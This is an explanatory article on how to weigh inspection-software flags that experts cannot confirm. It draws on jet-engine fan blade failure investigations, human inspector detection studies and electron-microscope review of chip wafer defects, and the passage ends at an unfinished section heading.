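# When AI inspection finds defects that experts cannot confirm

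## What it means to check a machine's finding

Industrial inspection means checking manufactured parts and working equipment for faults that could make them fail or put them outside their specification. People do much of this by looking at blades, welds, castings, circuit boards and the undersides of bridges. Factories and repair shops also use non-destructive testing, which examines a part with sound, heat, X-rays, electric currents or dyes without damaging it. Increasingly, software reads the resulting images and sensor records and reports the parts that may be faulty. Some of these programs are anomaly detectors, models trained mostly on parts without defects that score how much a new part differs from them. They suit factories where defects are too rare to supply many examples. The review *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Applications, Its Challenges, Solutions, and Future Directions*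 (2025) lists one that was trained without any defective samples and reached 87.8% accuracy on a set of aerospace welds. According to the review, inspection models paired with good optical sensors can also do work that human operators cannot.

If that is so, some of the software's reports will describe defects that the responsible expert cannot find. The expert sees no defect but has to pass or reject the part before anyone knows whether the software was wrong or the check was too weak.

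### From signal to decision

*Comparative Analysis of Human Operators and Advanced Technologies in the Visual Inspection* (2022), a study from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, describes software for inspecting individual compressor blades removed from jet engines. A camera photographs the blade, and the software reduces the noise in the image, converts it to greyscale and traces the blade's outline with an edge detector. It then compares that outline with the outline of an undamaged blade and draws a rectangle wherever the two differ.

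The rectangle is a flag, a machine's report that something in a part or a sensor record may be wrong. Other systems give a heatmap, an overlay marking the image regions that contributed most to the model's output. An inspector then does a recheck, trying to confirm the flag by looking again or using another tool. After that, somebody decides whether to return the blade to an engine, scrap it or hold it for more tests.

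Judging whether the decision was right requires the ground truth, which is the best available record of whether a defect was there, and knowledge of how people made that record. Often the record is only another expert's opinion. Destructive examination, which means cutting the part open to look, gives a strong record but destroys the part.

People easily confuse two questions about a flag: whether something is there, and whether it matters. Inspectors use the word "indication" for a signal that needs interpreting and may or may not come from a defect. An anomaly is a departure from what the system has learned as normal, harmful or not. A defect is a physical condition that breaks the specification or impairs the part. A nuisance is a real physical feature that does no harm. In the Canterbury tests, most of the outline software's false flags came from dirt built up on the blade edges, which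 made the outline differ from the reference but was harmless.

Sometimes only a measurement can show whether a flaw is harmful. *Visual Inspection Reliability Study*, a presentation by Judi See (2014) of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, shows two folds in the metal foil of a weapon component, one acceptable and the other grounds for rejection because of its size. If a machine flags such a fold and an inspector writes "no defect", the inspector may have seen no fold, or may have seen one and judged it small enough to accept. The inspection record should distinguish these cases, because the inspector disagrees with the machine about what is there only in the first.

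The same ambiguity affects the machine's score. *A Real-Time On-Device Defect Detection Framework for Laser Power-Meter Sensors* (2025) reports that most of its detector's apparent false positives were faint but genuine defects in parts that people had labelled good. It recommends updating the inspection specification and relabelling such borderline cases, which would count many of the errors as correct detections. This recommendation combines a claim about what is on the sensor with a decision about what should count as a defect. Relabelling in the detector's favour automatically raises its score, so the evidence for each new label has to come from another source.

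### Why a recheck finds nothing

When the only question is whether a defect is there, an expert may find nothing because the defect is beyond what a person can perceive with the tools at hand. In *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges*, Campbell, Snyder and colleagues (2019) hung steel specimens with known cracks from a test frame at Purdue University and had working bridge inspectors examine them from a man-lift. On weathering steel, which forms a coat of rust, 11 inspectors found an average of 11% of the cracks, and six of the inspectors found none. The researchers then dropped this part of the test because rust had spread across the cracks and made them undetectable.

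In other cases, the expert could see the defect with better access or more time. The same 11 inspectors found only 4% of the bridge cracks from the ground, partly because the girder's bottom flange hid some of them. *Evaluation of expert skills in refinery patrol inspection* reports that expert inspectors found roughly 19 to 41% of defects in a simulated refinery, compared with about 50 to 90% in earlier studies. The inspectors had two minutes and could not use touch, hearing or smell, and the paper lists both limits as possible causes of the lower rate.

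The machine may also flag a part that has no defect because of glare, noise or a quirk of the model. The Canterbury outline software flagged 27.8% of the blades without defects in its test.

A defect that people cannot perceive, a defect that is hidden, and a false flag all look the same to the person rechecking the part. If people cannot perceive the defect, the inspector needs a different instrument. If it is hidden, the inspector needs to dismantle the part or spend more time on it. If the flag is false, the part should pass.

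People can also look straight at a defect and not report it. *Evaluation of Influence Factors on the Visual Inspection Performance* (2021), another Canterbury study, tracked the eyes of engine-shop staff as they judged images of blades. One image came from a borescope, a camera on a tube that reaches inside an assembled engine. The researchers compared several participants' recordings for that image and found that all of them had lingered on the damaged area, but only the borescope inspector had marked it. The others had probably noticed the irregularity and wrongly judged it acceptable, much as inspectors of jet engine fan blades have explained away real cracks.

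### What a failed recheck is worth

How much someone's failure to see a defect should lower belief that it exists depends on two rates, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of real defects that a machine or person reports, and specificity is the share of sound parts that a machine or person passes.

In a hypothetical factory, 500 of 100,000 parts (0.5%) are defective. An inspection machine with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 475 of the defective parts and 1,990 (2%) of the 99,500 sound ones. Its predictive value, the share of flags that are real defects, is therefore 475 out of 2,465, or 19.3%. About four flags in five are false, even though the machine errs on few parts, because sound parts outnumber defective ones by 199 to 1. If 5% of the parts were defective, the same machine's predictive value would be 71%.

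Suppose an expert rechecks a flagged part and finds no defect. The table shows the recheck results for two experts. Both have 95% specificity, but one finds 80% of defects of this kind and the other finds 5%.

| Group of parts | Defective | Sound | Chance of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parts | 500 | 99,500 | 0.5% |
| Flagged by the machine | 475 | 1,990 | 19.3% |
| Flagged, and the 80% expert sees nothing | 95 | about 1,891 | 4.8% |
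| Flagged, and the 5% expert sees nothing | about 451 | about 1,891 | 19.3% |

If the 80% expert sees nothing, the chance of a defect falls to a quarter of what it was. The same report from the 5% expert does not change the chance, because this expert reports a defect in 5% of defective parts and also in 5% of sound ones. For the same reason, a confirmation from this expert would not change it either.

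The quantity behind the table is the likelihood ratio of a negative result. A defective part gets through the recheck with probability 1 − sensitivity, and a sound part gets through with probability equal to the specificity. Dividing one by the other gives

(1 − sensitivity) / specificity.

Medicine uses the same formula for diagnostic tests. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, the resulting ratio ranges from 0, when a negative result excludes the disease, to 1, when it has no diagnostic value. Applying the ratio means converting the chance of a defect to odds, multiplying by the ratio, and converting the result back to a chance. The flagged part starts at odds of 475 to 1,990, or 0.239. For the 80% expert, the ratio is 0.20 / 0.95 = 0.21, so the odds fall to 0.050, a chance of 4.8%. For the 5% expert, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, so the odds stay the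 same.

The multiplication assumes that the machine's errors are independent of the expert's among defective parts, and also among sound ones. Among defective parts, the expert must be as likely to find the defect in parts the machine flags as in parts it misses. Among sound parts, the expert must be no more likely to report a defect in parts the machine flags than in the others. The assumption fails when the machine and the expert tend to err on the same parts.

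### When to reject a part in doubt

A chance of 4.8% sounds like a reason to pass the part. Whether it is one depends on what each mistake costs. Write p for the chance of a defect, C_miss for the cost of passing a defective part and C_false for the cost of rejecting a sound one. Passing the part has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Rejection is the cheaper choice when p × C_miss is larger than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to

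p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false rejection, the factory should hold any part whose chance of being defective is above 1/101, or about 1%. It should therefore hold a part with a 4.8% chance, even though a competent expert found nothing. Passing every flagged part that the 80% expert could not confirm would let 95 defective parts through, which would cost as much as 9,500 false rejections. Rejecting them all would falsely reject about 1,891 sound parts. Passing them is cheaper only if a miss costs less than about 20 times as much as a false rejection.

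The rule also shows how reliable an expert must be before a clean recheck can release a part. If specificity stays at 95%, the expert must find at least 96% of defects of the flagged kind to bring the chance of a defect under 1%. Several weaker checks can also meet this standard because, as *Likelihood ratios* explains, the ratios of successive tests multiply. If two experts who each find 80% of these defects both find nothing, the chance is 1.05%, just over the limit, and a third such expert who finds nothing lowers it to 0.2%. These figures hold only if the experts err independently, which is unlikely when they have the same training and use the same lamp.

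Engine-shop staff seem to follow a rough version of this rule already. In the eye-tracking study they rejected a large share of the sound blades, and the researchers suggest that people in aviation take a blade out of service when they are unsure. The researchers also suggest that participants may have rejected more blades because they knew someone was recording their performance, and because the sample held far more defective blades than they would see in a normal day's work.

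### How reliable human inspectors are

The 80% in the example is close to what people achieve on average. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual error rate in visual inspection as 20 to 30%, a figure from work published in 1975. Only very simple accept-or-reject tasks come near one error in a thousand. Inspectors miss defects much more often than they raise false alarms. See's earlier review of research since the 1950s, summarised in her 2014 presentation, found that individuals differed widely, that no defect was detected by every inspector, and that detection changed over time.

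In *Visual inspection reliability for precision manufactured parts*, See (2015) used her own experiment to test whether those figures held for nuclear weapons parts. In it, 82 inspectors examined 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. The parts were foil tabs from components critical to detonation and to safety. The plan called for people who had routinely inspected parts for at least a year, and it had them train to 90% accuracy before they began. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly better than an industry average of 80%, but also rejected 35% of the acceptable ones. If such an inspector accepted a flagged part in the worked example, the part would still have a 5.2% chance of being defective.

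The experiment also tested a recheck, in which a second inspector examined the tabs that an earlier inspector had judged with low or medium confidence. The preliminary results suggested that this might improve accuracy, but the full data showed that it was neither an effective nor an efficient way to do so. This suggests that asking a colleague to look again may not be a good way to settle doubts about a part.

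Inspectors' accuracy depends heavily on the type of defect, which an average doesn't show. In See's preliminary data, accuracy ranged from about 10% for some types to about 90% for others. The range was even wider in the eye-tracking study, in which fifty practitioners from an engine shop each judged 137 images of blades, making 6,850 judgements in all. They caught every nick and 95.5% of tears, but only 19% of dents on the blade surface, 11% of cracks and 8% of blocked cooling holes. The few people who spotted a blockage named it correctly 87.5% of the time, so they seem to have known what to look for. If the sensitivity in the worked example is changed to the 11% for cracks and the specificity stays at 95%, a recheck that finds no defect lowers the chance of one from 19.3% to 18.3%.

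Those blade figures have two weaknesses. Cracks and blockages occurred only on turbine blades, and the study included few of them. The ground truth came from two experts who looked at the same images, so a blade with a defect that neither could see would have counted as sound. If that happened, the true detection rates are lower still.

In the Purdue bridge test, the researchers made the cracks themselves, so they could check inspectors' findings against known defects. On painted steel, the easiest condition in the test, 30 inspectors each spent about four hours on 147 specimens with 70 cracks. They found 65% of the cracks on average. The best inspector found 86% and the worst 31%. A one-inch crack had a 50% chance of being found, and the chance reached 90% only at five and a half inches. All 30 inspectors missed the same three cracks, one of them more than three inches long, but 23 found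 the smallest of the 70, a half-inch crack at a rivet hole. False calls ranged from 14 to 268 per inspector, and inspectors who made more of them did not find more cracks.

Experience is a weak predictor of how well an inspector will do. In the bridge data, inspectors with more years on the job had very slightly lower detection rates, and Campbell and colleagues recommend that inspectors pass a practical test on known cracks. Performance is also hard to predict in airport security. Ann Speed studied more than 1,000 baggage screeners and found no test or set of tests that explained more than 4% of the variation in their accuracy.

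Better viewing conditions help, but stronger magnification can make people miss more. In the eye-tracking study, accuracy rose from 63.8% on borescope images to 82.6% on photographs of single blades. Staff in the companion study reached 84.0% when they could hold the blade and feel its edges. Participants in *Effects of magnification modes and location cues on visual inspection performance* found 57% of 336 targets with no false alarms, and they missed fewer at the lower magnification, 2×.

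A machine is not by default a better judge than a person. In the companion study, the outline software was 48.8% accurate, while people who saw the same photographs were 76.2% accurate. On borescope images, a commercial AI prototype was 47.4% accurate, compared with 63.8% for the same people. The prototype result comes from one system in 2022, which was given still images instead of the video it would normally use. A 3D scanner, which measures the blade's shape with patterns of projected light, found every defect, although the researchers did not test it on dirty blades. All three systems gave the same result each time they examined the same blade, while people agreed with their own earlier verdict 82.5% of the time. This consistency does not confirm a finding, because running software again on the same photograph adds no evidence if it always gives the same result.

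Most of these rates come from people searching a whole part with no hint of where to look, whereas a recheck starts from a flag, often with a box around the spot. See and colleagues divide inspection into searching and deciding, and they consider searching the more error-prone step. An expert who follows a flag may therefore do better than the published rates on defects that people miss because they don't look in the right place. The flag will help little when people see the defect but misjudge it, as with the borescope image, and not at all when rust has closed over the crack. To get a sensitivity for the formula, a factory has to measure it under the conditions of the recheck, on flagged parts whose true state it knows and with the tools its experts will use.

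## Jet engine fan blades: warnings that inspectors explained away

In February 2018 a fan blade broke off inside an engine of a United Airlines Boeing 777, and in February 2021 the same thing happened on another United 777. Both aircraft landed safely and nobody was hurt. Thermal images taken years earlier showed faint warm spots at or very near the place where each crack began. Inspectors had seen the spots and decided they were harmless.

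Both blades were certainly cracked by the time they broke. It is harder to say whether the inspectors should have known, because that depends on what else causes such spots and what the inspectors could have done to find out.

The engines belong to Pratt & Whitney's PW4000 family and have a fan 112 inches across with 22 titanium blades, each about 40 inches long. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2022), on a similar failure at Japan Airlines, explains how the company makes the blades. To save weight, it cuts pockets into two titanium plates and bonds them together, leaving cavities inside the blade with ribs between them. The dyes that inspectors use to find surface cracks can't reveal a crack that starts on a cavity wall until it has grown through to the outside of the blade.

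### How thermal acoustic imaging works

Pratt & Whitney developed thermal acoustic imaging around 2005 to find cracks on those inner walls. At the company's repair shop in East Hartford, Connecticut, workers strip off the blade's protective coating and cover the blade with a paint that conducts and radiates heat. They attach transducers to the root to vibrate the whole blade with sound. If the two faces of a crack touch, they rub together and friction heats them. The heat spreads to the outer surface, where an infrared camera records it as a bright spot.

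The camera takes 33 frames of each side of the blade. Software then amplifies the temperature differences and, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board, highlights any frame in which it detects an indication. The method is less reliable where the metal is thick, because it depends on the outer surface warming.

An inspector looks at the frames on a monitor and decides what caused each spot. Loose paint or grit in a cavity can cause a spot, and neither is a reason to take a blade out of service. If the inspector is unsure, workers can repaint the blade and scan it again. The inspector can also send the blade and its images to a process engineer, who can examine the blade with ultrasound or X-rays.

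The two failures are evidence about what happens after a flag, when a person has to judge a signal from a place that nobody can see. That problem is much the same whether engineers wrote the software's rules or the software learned them. However, the accident reports describe image-processing software, and nothing in them suggests that it learned from examples, so the failures provide no evidence about how accurate AI inspection is or how often it raises false flags.

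The East Hartford inspectors did have one advantage over someone checking a neural network's output. They knew what physical process made a bright spot, so they had a short list of harmless explanations and could test each one.

### United 1175: two indications put down to paint

On 13 February 2018, United flight 1175 was about 120 miles from Honolulu when a fan blade in its right engine broke just above the root. The pilots heard a loud bang, and the aircraft shook violently and rolled to the right. Most of the engine's inlet and outer covers fell into the Pacific. The crew shut the engine down and landed in Honolulu.

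In its *Aviation Incident Final Report*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air accidents, traced the break to a fatigue crack that had started at an internal cavity. Pratt & Whitney had scanned the blade in March 2010 and July 2015. The 2010 images contained a small indication where the crack later began, and the 2015 images contained a larger one in the same area. Inspectors attributed both indications to the paint, and the 2015 record contains the single word "paint". The engine flew another 1,464 cycles, each a takeoff and a landing, before the blade broke.

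Paint could plausibly explain either indication alone, but it is a poor explanation of both. Workers paint the blade for each scan, so a fault in the 2010 paint would not have lasted until 2015. A second, larger fault would have had to appear in the same place. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 sound blade in 50 has a paint fault in any given frame. If the faults arise independently, only 1 sound blade in 2,500 would have one in that frame at both scans. The proportion would be higher if something about the surface made paint lift there repeatedly. By contrast, a growing crack should produce a small spot and then a larger one. The two sets of images together were therefore much better evidence than either set alone.

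The shop had two inspectors for this method. The engineers who developed it trained the first inspector, who then trained the second. The second inspector passed the blade in 2015. Each had about 40 hours of on-the-job training. Certification in ultrasonic or eddy current inspection, two established methods, takes 40 hours in a classroom and at least 1,200 hours of practice. Pratt & Whitney did not have to set up a formal training programme because it classed thermal acoustic imaging as a "new and emerging technology", and it still did so in 2018, after inspecting more than 9,000 blades. The company once offered a course on the method, but it kept both inspectors out of the course to work through a backlog of blades.

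The inspection room also produced false signals. Afternoon sun came through its large windows in summer and left ghost images on the scans. Workers from the hot shop floor came in to cool down, and the camera recorded their body heat. Inspectors therefore had good reason to believe that some bright spots did not indicate defects.

When the inspector rejected a blade, it went to an engineer for further evaluation. The company scrapped the blade if it was cracked and returned it to the overhaul process if it was sound. The inspector told investigators that he never heard which had happened, so he could have rejected sound blades for years without knowing it. His 34 years at the company gave him plenty of practice inspecting blades, but almost no feedback on his judgments with this method.

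Even full reports on the rejected blades would not have revealed the cracks he missed, because nobody routinely checked the blades he passed. A missed crack would be found only at a later inspection or when the blade broke. Inspectors also had few cracks to learn from. Thermal acoustic imaging found seven cracked blades before Pratt & Whitney added ultrasonic inspection in 2021, or about one every two years for the whole shop. To give inspectors regular practice at recognising cracks, the company would have had to mix blades with known cracks, or stored images of them, into their normal work.

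The NTSB attributed the wrong verdict to Pratt & Whitney's continued use of the "new and emerging" label, which had allowed the company to go without formal training and certification. It listed the missing feedback as a contributing factor. After the failure, Pratt & Whitney developed a training curriculum, tinted the windows and put up flashing lights to keep people out of the room during a scan. It also reviewed the scan records of all 9,606 blades of this type that it had inspected.

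### United 328: an indication reviewed twice and passed twice

One of those records was for a blade on another United 777. On 20 February 2021, the blade broke off while that aircraft was climbing out of Denver as flight 328, and the right engine caught fire. Parts of the engine's covers fell over about 40 acres of Broomfield, Colorado, including a public park. The crew landed 24 minutes after takeoff with the engine still burning.

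Pratt & Whitney had last scanned the blade in April 2016. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, published in September 2023, the software identified two low-level indications on the convex side of the blade, very close to where the crack later began. The inspector classed them as "extraneous" and concluded they probably came from noise in the camera's sensor or loose grit in the cavity.

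For indications like these, the written procedure at the time called for workers to strip and repaint the blade for a second scan, or for the inspector to send the images to a team for review. The NTSB found no evidence that either happened.

In 2018, the Honolulu failure led to the review of old records, including this blade's 2016 data. The reviewers accepted the earlier interpretation and left the blade in service. They knew by then that an inspector had mistaken a crack for a paint fault, so they had reason to be suspicious. But they were judging the same images, apparently with the first verdict in front of them, and camera noise or grit could still explain the spots. A new scan would have provided new evidence, but it would have required removing the blade from the engine of an aircraft in service and sending it to East Hartford.

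Investigators can use the fracture surface to check the images without relying on anyone's interpretation of them. As a fatigue crack grows, each flight leaves a fine line on the metal. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt told reporters that these lines would let investigators date the start of the crack fairly closely, according to Aviation Week's *Metal-Fatigue Signs Link United 777 Fan Blade Failure With 2018 Incident* (2021). Metallurgists estimated that the crack in the Denver blade had taken 3,150 cycles to grow from 0.063 to 0.199 inches deep, but the blade had flown only 2,979 cycles since the 2016 scan. If the estimate is right, the crack was already at least 0.063 inches deep when the inspector looked at the images. The NTSB wrote only that the two indications were "likely" associated with the crack.

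### How much the inspectors could have known

In the inspectors' defense, cracks were rare. By January 2023 the NTSB had listed 17 confirmed cracked blades, plus three that had broken off at full length in service. Compared with the 9,606 blades in the record review, those 20 amount to roughly one in 500. Harmless indications seem to have been much more frequent, although neither NTSB report gives a count and the 2023 report says only that inspectors encountered them "occasionally".

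Aviation Week's *Fan Blade Fatigue Evidence In United 777 Engine Failure* put the number of blades removed in the record review at about 300. Thermal acoustic imaging had found seven confirmed cracks in its history before ultrasonic inspection began, which suggests that nearly all of the 300 had either a harmless indication or a crack that nobody confirmed. An inspector who called every faint spot harmless would probably have been right nearly every time.

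The Denver blade's age also gave little reason for suspicion. In 2016 it had flown about 12,300 cycles, and it broke before it had used a quarter of the life expected of a normal blade. Investigators later found two manufacturing faults that the inspector could not have known about. Carbon, probably from a dirty gas supply, had contaminated the cavity walls, and a machining error had raised the stress where the crack started. But the seven cracked blades that thermal acoustic imaging did find had flown between 10,775 and 29,351 cycles, so a crack at 12,300 cycles was not unheard of, though some of the seven may have been found only after 2016.

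Hindsight makes the inspectors look worse than they were. The people who re-examined the images in 2021 already knew that the blade had broken and where, which made a faint mark at the crack's origin much easier to take seriously. Investigators also examine failed blades most closely. If hundreds of sound blades had equally faint marks, the two marks on the Denver blade would have been weak evidence of a crack. Judging the inspectors fairly requires knowing how many sound blades had similar marks, and that number is not public.

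The Japan Airlines failure makes it more believable that the spots on the Denver blade were really there, because it shows that people who search an old image for a crack they know about do not always see one. On 4 December 2020, a blade of the same type broke on a 777 that had just left Naha in Okinawa. Pratt & Whitney had scanned it in June 2018, after the improvements that followed the Honolulu failure. Investigators knew exactly which frame to look at, and they found no trace of a defect in it. The Japan Transport Safety Board estimated from the lines on the fracture that the crack had been about 0.055 inches deep at the time of the scan. Pratt & Whitney's revised detection rates gave the method about a 35% chance of finding a crack of that depth in that part of the blade. The board concluded that the inspectors could not have found it even by following the procedure.

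According to the same figures, the chance of detecting a crack where the Japanese one began reaches 90% only at a depth of 0.085 to 0.090 inches. The Denver crack also started at an internal radius, where two inner surfaces meet in a curve. If the figures apply to it, a crack slightly deeper than 0.063 inches would have been near the limit of what the method could find. It would be expected to leave a weak signal or none, so the faintness of the spots was weak evidence against a crack.

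None of the points in the inspectors' favour explains why nobody did the second scan. In 2016 the procedure required the inspector to get more evidence about an ambiguous spot rather than guess what it was, and each of his harmless explanations would have been easy to test. Random camera noise should not reappear in the same place on a second scan, and a paint fault should disappear when workers strip and repaint the blade. A crack would remain after both. Grit might also remain, but an engineer could look for it with X-rays or ultrasound.

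The extra work would also have been cheap. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later estimated that a thermal acoustic inspection takes 22 hours of labour, costing $1,870. That figure excludes the cost of keeping an engine out of use, but in 2016 the blade was already in the shop. A broken blade can damage an aircraft so badly that, under the cost rule in the previous section, even a small chance of a crack justified a second scan.

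The procedure also relied on inspectors to recognize when they were unsure. It told them to send a blade to an engineer if they could not clearly evaluate an indication, so an inspector who was wrongly sure that a spot was grit would not send the blade on. Pratt & Whitney changed this on 4 March 2021, twelve days after the Denver failure. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board, inspectors must now refer any indication in a high-stress area to a team, even if they are sure it is harmless.

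A team that looks only at the original images could still repeat the mistake of 2018, so the change helps most if the team orders a new scan or uses another instrument.

### A second instrument and more frequent checks

After the Denver failure, the FAA grounded the affected 777s until their blades had passed a new thermal acoustic scan. Pratt & Whitney then added an ultrasonic inspection, in which a robot moves a probe over the blade and picks up sound reflected by flaws inside the metal. The NTSB reports that the ultrasonic inspection can detect cracks too small for thermal acoustic imaging. It does not work well on complicated shapes, so the robot covers only three high-stress areas, and thermal acoustic imaging still has to cover the rest.

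The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Pratt & Whitney Division Turbofan Engines* (2022) made both inspections compulsory from 15 April 2022. The table compares the new intervals with the old one.

| Inspection | Maximum interval before 2021 | Maximum interval from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal acoustic imaging, whole blade | 6,500 cycles | 1,000 cycles |
| Ultrasound, lower blade near the root | none required | 275 cycles |
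| Ultrasound, middle of the blade | none required | 550 cycles |

A blade that fails any of these inspections must come off before the next flight, even if nobody has seen the crack or confirmed it with a second method. This rule protects passengers by finding more cracks than either method would alone, but it also rejects more sound blades, which cost money to replace. If two methods each found 80% of cracks and passed 95% of sound blades, and their errors were independent, together they would find 96% of cracks and pass about 90% of sound blades.

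The shorter intervals also make a single wrong verdict less dangerous. The Japan Transport Safety Board estimated that the crack in the Japanese blade became deep enough to have a 90% chance of detection about 1,680 cycles before the blade broke. That whole period could easily pass between scans 6,500 cycles apart, but if scans are 1,000 cycles apart, at least one must fall within it, along with about six ultrasonic inspections of the lower blade. Cracks of this kind grow at a fairly steady rate once they are large enough to detect, so an inspector who wrongly passes a faint indication will probably see a stronger one next time. This works only if someone compares the new result with the old one. In 2015 the indication on the Honolulu blade had grown since 2010, and the inspector still attributed it to paint.

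### What cutting blades open can prove

By 31 January 2023, ultrasound had also produced indications in 102 blades. Pratt & Whitney cut open 15 of them and confirmed cracks in nine. The NTSB does not say what caused the signals in the other six. Cutting a blade open is about the best way to check for cracks in one that has not broken, although it can still miss a very small crack if the cut passes beside it.

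Nine of the 15 flagged blades that were cut had cracks, but this 60% rate can't be assumed for the 87 that nobody had cut, because Pratt & Whitney gave priority to blades whose ultrasonic signals looked most like cracks. At the same rate, about 52 of the 87 would be cracked. If the company's engineers are good at recognising such signals, the number should be lower.

The published numbers are not enough to work out how much less common cracks are among the uncut blades. The next table shows how the predictive value of an ultrasonic flag changes with the share of uncut blades that are cracked, assuming all 15 cut blades were judged correctly.

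| Share of the 87 uncut blades with a crack | Cracked blades among all 102 | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 9% |
| 10% | about 18 | 17% |
| 30% | about 35 | 34% |
| 60% | about 61 | 60% |
| 100% | 96 | 94% |

Without an assumption about the uncut blades, the true crack rate could be anywhere from 9% to 94%. If the engineers' ranking is no worse than chance, the 60% row is a reasonable upper guide, but that figure is uncertain because it rests on only 15 blades. If the 15 had been a random sample from a large group, nine cracks would have been compatible with a true rate of about 36% to 80%.

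Statisticians who study medical tests call this verification bias, which arises when a test's result influences who gets the definitive examination. If a hospital operates only on the patients with the most alarming scans, it will find disease in most of them. If it then applies that rate to everyone with an abnormal scan, it will overestimate how often a scan is right. Reports that give only the confirmed cases make the problem harder to spot. FlightGlobal's story on the NTSB findings in September 2023 mentioned the nine cracked blades but not the 102 indications or the 15 blades that the company cut open.

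Pratt & Whitney had a good reason for its choice, because engineers learn more about how cracks start and grow from cracked blades than from sound ones. The examinations showed, for example, that every confirmed crack deeper than 0.016 inches had grown through repeated flight loads. The causes included machining faults, surface damage and contamination. But the same 15 blades are a poor basis for estimating how often the ultrasound is right.

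The company could answer the second question by cutting a few blades chosen at random from those with less suspicious signals. If it cut ten of the 87 and found no cracks, it could be 95% confident that no more than about a quarter of the group were cracked. That result would rule out the lower rows of the table, though it would not give a precise rate.

Cutting up flagged blades also cannot show how many cracks the ultrasound misses. To learn that, someone would have to examine blades that had passed, or measure detection rates on known flaws, as the nuclear industry does with welds. At present, a missed crack is discovered when a later inspection finds it or the blade breaks. Failures prove that some dismissed indications were real, but a blade that keeps flying does not prove that its indication was harmless. The Denver blade flew for almost five years after its 2016 scan, and for most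 of that time the decision to dismiss its indication would have looked correct.

Little has become public since the NTSB's 2023 report. In May 2026 the FAA adopted another rule for the same engine models, *Airworthiness Directives; Pratt & Whitney RTX Corporation* (2026), but it appears not to concern the fan blades. The latest available count of cracked blades seems to be from January 2023, which leaves the condition of the 87 uncut blades unknown.

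## Chip wafers: defects that the microscope does not find again

Pratt & Whitney cut open only a small share of its flagged blades. Chip factories have far more flags and a cheaper way to check them. They build chips on wafers, thin silicon discs that each hold many copies of the same chip, called dies. At the end of production, they test the dies electrically, including those that no inspection tool flagged.

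Engineers can't wait for that test, because a faulty machine could ruin many more wafers in the meantime. They use inspection flags mainly to find and fix problems in the process, and they check the flags with an electron microscope. The microscope shows nothing wrong at some of the flagged sites.

### From optical flag to microscope image

An optical tool can scan a whole wafer, but it can't resolve the smallest defects. A scanning electron microscope (SEM), which sweeps a focused beam of electrons over the surface, shows details a few nanometres across, but only in a small area at a time. Factories therefore use the optical tool to choose which sites to examine and the microscope to identify what is there.

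Gilad Reut of Applied Materials, which sells both kinds of tool, explains how the optical step works. The tool images each area and subtracts a reference image of a similar area assumed to be sound. The difference image is dark where the two match, and a defect typically leaves a bright spot. Software marks the spot as a suspected defect if its signal is strong enough compared with the background noise. A second program then cuts the list from millions of suspects to thousands or hundreds, and the microscope goes to the coordinates of the remaining sites.

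A defect can be too small for the optical tool to resolve and still change the light enough to leave a spot. The flag then gives a location but little information about the cause.

Engineers call a flagged site where the microscope shows no defect "SEM non-visual", and some factories label it "Not Found". Rebecca Howland and Christina Wang of the toolmaker KLA-Tencor (now KLA) write in Semiconductor Digest's *The Dangerous Disappearing Defect* that this category is far too often the largest in a factory's defect chart. They think "Not Found Again" would be more accurate, since one instrument did find something. KLA sells these tools, so it benefits if factories believe that the flags are usually real and that a newer microscope would confirm more of them.

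### Four explanations for an empty image

One possible cause is a false event, in which static electricity or noise inside the optical tool produces a flag where the wafer is sound. Howland and Wang say that better hardware and software have virtually eliminated false events, and they offer no way to test for one. A factory could test for one by scanning the wafer again with the same optical tool. A random glitch should not recur at the same coordinates, while the other three causes would still be present.

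Their claim seems to conflict with Applied Materials' *Separating the Signal from the Noise*, which puts the nuisance share of optical flags above 90% for the most advanced chips. Part of the difference is in the definitions, since Howland and Wang count a flag as a false event only if nothing physical caused it, whereas Applied Materials also counts harmless features as false alarms. The settings matter too. *Range-Based Real-Time Scanning Electron Microscope Non-Visual Binner* (2017), a KLA-Tencor patent application, explains that a factory may lower its detection threshold to avoid missing real defects, which produces more false positives.

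The microscope may also be aimed at the wrong place. If its coordinates don't line up with those of the optical tool, the defect can lie just outside the image. Operators of older microscopes searched a wider area and then zoomed in, but a wider image has lower resolution, so the smallest defects could disappear from it. The remedy is to make the stages that move the wafer more accurate and then revisit the site. If the defect appears, misalignment was the cause. Howland and Wang report that newer tools had greatly reduced the number of non-visual sites in this way, but *Reducing Time‑to‑Result in Wafer Physical Defect Review* (2026) still describes finding flagged sites again as a bottleneck, particularly on repetitive structures and for defects with low contrast.

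In other cases the defect is in an earlier layer, under a film that light passes through but the electron beam does not. The microscope then correctly shows an undamaged surface. If the factory inspected the earlier layer, engineers can compare the defect maps of the two layers. A flag at the same coordinates on both suggests that the defect was there before the film covered it.

The last explanation is harmless variation, such as a slightly rough edge on a circuit line. The optical tool flags the edge because it differs from the one on another die. A microscope image of that line alone offers no comparison, so a reviewer may see an ordinary line. Howland and Wang leave this diagnosis to the engineer's expertise once the engineer has ruled out the other explanations. The engineer can give such sites their own category, or change the wavelength, aperture or polarization of the light so that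 the tool flags fewer of them.

Changing the light is a weak test of whether the variation was harmless, because the flags would also disappear if the new settings made the tool less sensitive to a real defect. *Investigation of a methodology for in-film defects detection* (Kiyotomi, Dauendorffer and colleagues, 2014) describes this difficulty with defects inside the films coated onto wafers. Such defects are usually invisible to the scanning electron microscope (SEM), so an engineer tuning the optical tool may mistake them for noise, even though they would reduce the number of working chips.

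An empty microscope image is therefore strong evidence against a surface particle, provided the microscope is in the right place, but it is almost no evidence against a defect beneath an opaque film. The likelihood ratio from the opening section is close to 0 for the particle and close to 1 for the buried defect.

### Using the rate of non-visual sites

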